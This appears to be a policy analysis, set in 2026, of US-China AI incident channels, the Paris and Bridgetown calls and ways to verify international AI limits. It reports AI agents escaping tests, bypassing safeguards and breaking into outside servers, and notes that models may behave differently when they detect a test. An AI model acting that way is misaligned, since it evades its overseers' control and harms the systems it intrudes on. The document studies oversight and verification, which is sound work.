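The OpenAI model that got into Australia's health statistics service in June 2026 can serve as an example. It did so during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Suppose the server had belonged to China's health insurance agency. With a working channel, events might run like this:

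1. OpenAI's engineers see in their logs that the model has reached a Chinese government server. They stop it and save the record of what it did.
2. The company informs the American government.
3. An American official decides that the intrusion is serious enough to report.
4. The official sends Beijing an alert that identifies the server, the time, the developer and what the model did, and confirms that it has stopped.
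5. A Chinese official on duty acknowledges the alert and passes it to the agency that runs the server and to the people who would order a response to a cyberattack.
6. Chinese technicians compare the alert with their own logs and close the gap the model used. Beijing asks follow-up questions and holds off on retaliation.
7. Experts from both countries later review what went wrong.

As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

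The threshold for reporting is hard to set. In this example the model damaged nothing and took no patient data, so an American official might decide that the incident does not need reporting. If China then discovered the intrusion itself, it would see an unexplained American break-in to a government computer. But if the two sides report every minor escape, staff may overlook a serious one.

The channel also depends on developers informing their governments, which the September announcements did not require. Australia learned of the real intrusion only months later, and an alert that late cannot prevent a misunderstanding.

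Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the alert, because a government that had hacked the server on purpose could send the same message and blame a runaway model. Sharing the model's activity logs would make the explanation more convincing but might reveal how capable the model is. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive.

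### Comparison with the Washington–Moscow line

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, originally as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. The 1963 agreement did not define an emergency, but a second agreement in 1971 listed specific events that each side had to report.

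| | Washington–Moscow | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Who receives a message** | Permanent staff, for prompt delivery to the head of government | Not announced |
| **What requires an alert** | Since 1971, events such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| **What the sender must do** | Try to make the weapon harmless | Not announced |
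| **Testing** | Operators exchange regular test messages | Not announced |

A serious AI incident is much harder to recognise than a possible nuclear explosion, so the AI channel needs a definition of an incident even more than the older nuclear line did. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

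A direct line also helps only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would fill most of these gaps. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, and existing defence channels would handle military AI.

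### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Public accounts differ considerably on what they agreed about AI.

| Account | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Bessent, in a television interview the next day | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own |
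| A report by a financial news site | The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety |
| China's foreign ministry | Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation; no specific mechanism |

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving more than one version of the military promise. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing to fire on a single truck, but the second probably would not. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

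The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. But Bessent, an American minister, is the only source for the 2026 military promise, whereas both governments published the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Until China confirms the promise, it is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement, although it covers more.

The "minimum guardrails" have even less support. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss how to define it. The phrase may be a loose description of the military promise or the incident channel.

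Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration the same day. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), affirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to extend the Lima pledge to Russia. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

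### Global rules and chips

At the APEC leaders' meeting, also on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management, EconoTimes reported. This position is consistent with his talks with Xi, because a bilateral channel gives no international body authority over American companies and Trump can close it whenever he likes. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

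Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

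The talks came at an awkward time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. On the day of the new restrictions, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains would affect the leaders' meeting. The spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service.

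The leaders met anyway, so chip controls do not automatically end the talks, but they do make technical cooperation harder. Chinese officials have treated the controls as part of the AI agenda since Geneva, while Bessent presents military safeguards as separate from competition. If American experts ask how a Chinese laboratory trains or tests a model, their Chinese counterparts may suspect that the answers will help the Commerce Department write its next restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the chip measures to test the limits of the détente.

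### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. In October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn, the ministry referred the question to the responsible department without naming it. Two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

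The White House may count the Shenzhen meeting as the round. The Yonhap news agency read the September fact sheet that way, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But the leaders had about an hour to discuss trade, Iran, energy and AI. That left little time to compare testing methods or agree on what counts as an incident, so the technical work would still need to be done.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. Reuters expected that meeting to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, but did not list an AI agreement among the likely results. The trade talks have moved faster than the AI talks, with a new Board of Trade holding its first meeting by video on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to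 advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust.

### Shared dangers or false comfort

People who favour narrow talks do not expect the two countries to trust each other. A scholar quoted in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises and a channel for incidents. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, names attacks by non-state groups and threats to critical infrastructure as other shared risks. He points out that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

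Some commentators doubt that promises will hold where the two countries compete. An article in China-US Focus warned that even parallel statements by both governments would be hard to verify and enforce. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Trump had said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

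The incident channel is the strongest case for narrow talks. Neither country gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so both have a reason to send honest warnings. The recipient can also check part of any alert against its own computers, without inspecting a foreign laboratory. A government may still hide an embarrassing incident, but the channel would be useful even if it carried only some of the warnings.

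The sceptics are more convincing about the military promise. An outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether a person chose the target. Even when an officer approves each target, one who does so every 20 seconds has hardly any time to question the system. In a crisis, a government that believed the other side had kept humans in charge might wait too long to take precautions, or might mistake a machine's error for a deliberate order. Verification would have to cover software and command procedures, which armed forces guard closely.

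Broader limits on frontier AI would be even harder. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted the September talks to address how people could lose control of the most advanced models. Experts can discuss that risk without inspections. But if the discussion led to a promise to slow development, each side would have reason to fear that the other was secretly cheating, and nothing announced in 2026 would help detect it.

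The two governments could make the channel more credible without solving these problems by naming the offices that will answer, agreeing on a few examples of reportable incidents, and running a drill with a fictional incident. Outsiders could check whether the drill took place, and both governments would learn how long an alert takes to reach someone who can act on it.

It is unclear whether the channel would survive a dispute between the two countries. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem as long as "you and I are in charge", but that assurance does not cover their successors. Godek and Elmgren cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea, as evidence that the two countries can sustain such talks. However, China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House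 of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Routine technical notices may be more likely to continue during a dispute. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

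## The three international calls of autumn 2026

Washington could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September to warn Beijing about an escaped American model, but neither government would have to warn anyone else. Leaders of other countries wanted wider arrangements and issued three non-binding appeals that autumn. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, France gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, and a summit in Barbados produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on 23 November.

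### Why leaders outside Washington and Beijing acted

Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that in mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms companies. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had warned publicly about the pace of AI development a week earlier, and Støre was discussing the subject with colleagues abroad. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for a slowdown that month, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

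Norway and Finland could also point to recent incidents. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions cases in which AI models bypassed test safeguards, exploited security flaws and broke into computers outside the test. It names no company, but the description fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on the day of the launch, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after that hack.

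Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call two days before he disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database. Australia has no frontier developer of its own to regulate.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The Call makes demands of three groups. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

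The strongest word in the text, "mandatory", appears in the demand on companies. No company can oblige its competitors to test their models. Only a legislature or regulator can, and the signatories did not promise to pass any law.

Testing before release would also have done little about the July hack, because OpenAI's agents broke out while they were being tested. To prevent such an incident, a developer has to secure the test and watch how models behave inside the company. The Call's demand for safety protocols could cover these measures, but the Call does not mention them explicitly.

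The third demand is new, since none of the four summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi had proposed an international body with a role in verification. The leaders call on states to "explore" such an institution but have not agreed to create one, and the Call sets no date for a proposal.

### What governments and developers promised in Paris

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, many of them by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The resulting text is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a "joint declaration" on the Canadian prime minister's website and the "Paris Declaration" in the Dutch government's version.

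Both companies and governments signed this text, which contains separate promises by each group and joint promises. The right-hand column gives the words that limit each promise.

| Who | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "Building on existing frameworks" |
| All signatories | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
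| All signatories | Comply strictly with rigorous safety standards | Those "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
| All signatories | Share information and set up early warning systems | They "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels, without fear of retaliation | For concerns about "systemic risks on reasonable grounds" |
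| Governments | Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | They "recognize the need" to do so |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Developers | Support evaluation by qualified independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices" |
| Developers | Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
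| Developers | Deal with the removal of safeguards from models | They "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it |

The shutdown promise is the most useful one because it covers training and internal use, where the July incident began. But its phrase "within their control" leaves out copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. It might also leave out a model that has copied itself to someone else's server, the case where a shutdown would be most urgent. Developers did not promise to demonstrate their shutdown mechanisms to anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mechanisms work.

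The promise to comply with national standards means little where no such standards exist. Three of the largest signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are American, and the United States has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. The promise means more in the EU, where the AI Act already imposes duties on these companies.

The Paris Call is weaker on incident reporting than the Call for Control had asked for. Its signatories say they are "committed" to alert systems, but they don't specify which incidents would require an alert, when it must be sent or which office should receive it. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, but if OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again, the text would not clearly oblige OpenAI to tell the French government.

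*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA has a good case, because in Seoul in 2024 companies had at least accepted a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, whereas the Paris Call has no deadlines. However, the Paris Call openly addresses loss of control, which the previous Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration did not mention, and its signatories include two of the leading developers. Macron has since proposed enforcing its principles by making them a condition of access to markets.

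### Who signed and who stayed away

Reports of the Call for Control's launch disagree on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names, but it includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, which matches the count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, and Aguirre gives 22. The call has gained support since.

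| Date | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not yet published |
| 9 November | No new count | 9 governments and 9 companies |
| 20 November | 32 countries and the European Commission | 17 countries and 10 developers |
| 23 November | No new count | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave the figures for 20 November, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and Macron gave those for 23 November. An early press count for Paris included only six governments, because it left out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, because it included Japan's Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch government's list.

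The Call for Control attracted countries from both the American and the Chinese camps. Its supporters included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November.

However, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch. Britain, France and Japan then signed the Paris Call, which only raises the question of whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and does not propose an institution. Britain's absence in September was odd, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Three days after signing in Paris, Britain also issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on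 Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers security and international governance.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. The nine companies that signed in Paris on the day included no Chinese developers and only two of the six companies behind the White House Accord, OpenAI and Anthropic.

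### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and research attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The summit excluded military AI, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text between governments.

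The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

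Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An alert about an escaped AI agent is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it, so the part of the Bridgetown agenda on capacity matters for safety as well as development.

At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that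 AI makers should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

Guterres asked states to develop the framework "within the next year". At the close of the summit he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, a much easier request to meet. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and member states had not chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise that person to make control of AI a priority, but a new Secretary-General need not adopt his deadline.

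States have occasions to meet it within or close to the year: the second UN Global Dialogue in May 2027, the review of the Global Digital Compact that autumn, and the British G20 presidency.

### The three texts compared

The table sets out the main duties in the three texts, with Guterres's appeal added because it has the only deadline.

| Text | Duty | Addressee | Deadline | Means of checking |
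|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Test models before release and admit independent evaluators | Companies | None | Evaluators could confirm their access |
| Call for Control | Coordinate standards and share incident reports | Governments and regional organisations | None | None |
| Call for Control | Explore an international institution | UN member states | None | Whether talks begin |
| Paris Call | Publish evaluation findings | Governments, researchers and developers | None | The public repository, once it exists |
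| Paris Call | Build shutdown mechanisms | Developers | None | None |
| Paris Call | Protect whistleblowers | Governments | None | Whether each country opens a channel |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Invest in AI capacity in developing countries | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | None reported | Budgets and grants, though with no agreed target |
| Guterres's appeal | Develop a framework with independent oversight | UN member states | November 2027 | Whether a text exists |

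The Paris repository would be the easiest place to start, because it needs no new institution and signatories could post evaluations they have already done. If it is still empty in a year, readers will have reason to doubt the other promises.

### What an institution would have to verify

Of the tasks that the Call for Control gives its proposed institution, setting standards is the most familiar, since many international bodies already do it. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is harder. If the threshold were the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, the institution would have to:

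1. agree with governments on a test for that ability;
2. examine the most capable models, including those that developers use only internally;
3. confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer is running;
4. know about every training run large enough to produce such a model.

Governments have made little progress on the first step. Ministers promised shared thresholds in Seoul in 2024 and did not deliver them. In the safety institutes' first joint exercise, one model's reading scores varied with the prompts each team used. A body that summons governments to an emergency meeting needs more reliable measurements. It could prescribe the prompts, tools and computing budget for each test, but a model that can detect a test may still behave differently when it is not being tested.

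The second step mostly requires permission. Testers can work on a developer's premises, so the weights don't have to leave the building. For the third step, the developer could give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the running copy, provided they trust the hardware that reports it.

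Researchers have worked most on the fourth step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory and that developers keep detailed records of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots match the records. They would also have to track chip sales, because a developer with enough unregistered chips could train a model in secret.

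*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, so if one failed, another could still catch a violation. Some rely on security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Its analysis covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips. As developers find ways to train strong models with fewer chips, more of the dangerous work could escape these checks.

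In Gan's model of a two-country race, even imperfect verification can deter cheating, because the other country can restart its own programme. Norway and Finland have no frontier programme to restart, so detection alone would warn them of cheating but give them no way to punish it.

Countries can build some monitoring before the great powers agree to binding rules. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors, although the treaty has never entered into force. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Sensors in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but an AI training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre. AI inspectors would need to get inside, and most of the relevant buildings and companies are under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

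The UN General Assembly could set up an institution over American objections, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. Without American and Chinese consent, such a body could collect incident reports, test released models in many languages and publish standards, but it could not verify a limit on training.

### Could customers force the door open?

Several people want countries without frontier developers to use their leverage as customers. In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron proposed making the Paris principles a condition of market access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a buyer should be able to tell a supplier "that's it. No more", and agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" for frontier models in an emergency. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted every country to license developers and exclude companies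 that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A kill switch would let Barbados stop its hospitals and banks from using a faulty model. It would not protect a Barbadian bank from an agent that escaped from a test in California, because the agent could attack the bank even if the bank was not the developer's customer. Mottley also agreed that a lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. Liability addresses the danger of an escaped agent better than a kill switch does, but a Barbadian court would struggle to collect from a company with no property there.

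Leverage over developers also depends on market size. A developer could stop selling in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, and lose little revenue. The EU has about 450 million people, and its AI Office can already demand information from developers and fine them. The European Commission's signature on the Call for Control therefore provides more leverage than most of the others, but it would affect companies only if the Commission used its legal powers.

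Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, objected to losing access to American models in June, and in September he signed the Call for Control. If Canada barred one of those models for failing a safety test, its companies would lose the same kind of access. A threat to exclude a model is more believable when a good substitute exists, for instance from Cohere or Mistral. Open-weight models are harder to exclude because people can keep using copies they have downloaded.

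The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed in Paris, have a different source of leverage because their companies make essential equipment for chip factories. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The two governments could in principle ask for verification features in those chips as a condition of continued supply, but American export rules cover much of this equipment because it contains American technology. Japan has also just joined the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains, and the Dutch were due to follow. Both would risk losing that partnership, and perhaps facing tariffs, for an inspection system that Washington opposes.

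These countries probably have enough leverage to get released models tested, if they act together. A developer will resist 32 different national tests, but it saves money by cooperating if passing a single test lets it sell in all 32 countries and the EU. Agreeing on such a test is mainly a coordination problem of a kind governments have solved before. Making market access depend on what a company does with its unreleased models would be much harder, because the US government could forbid the company to admit foreign inspectors.
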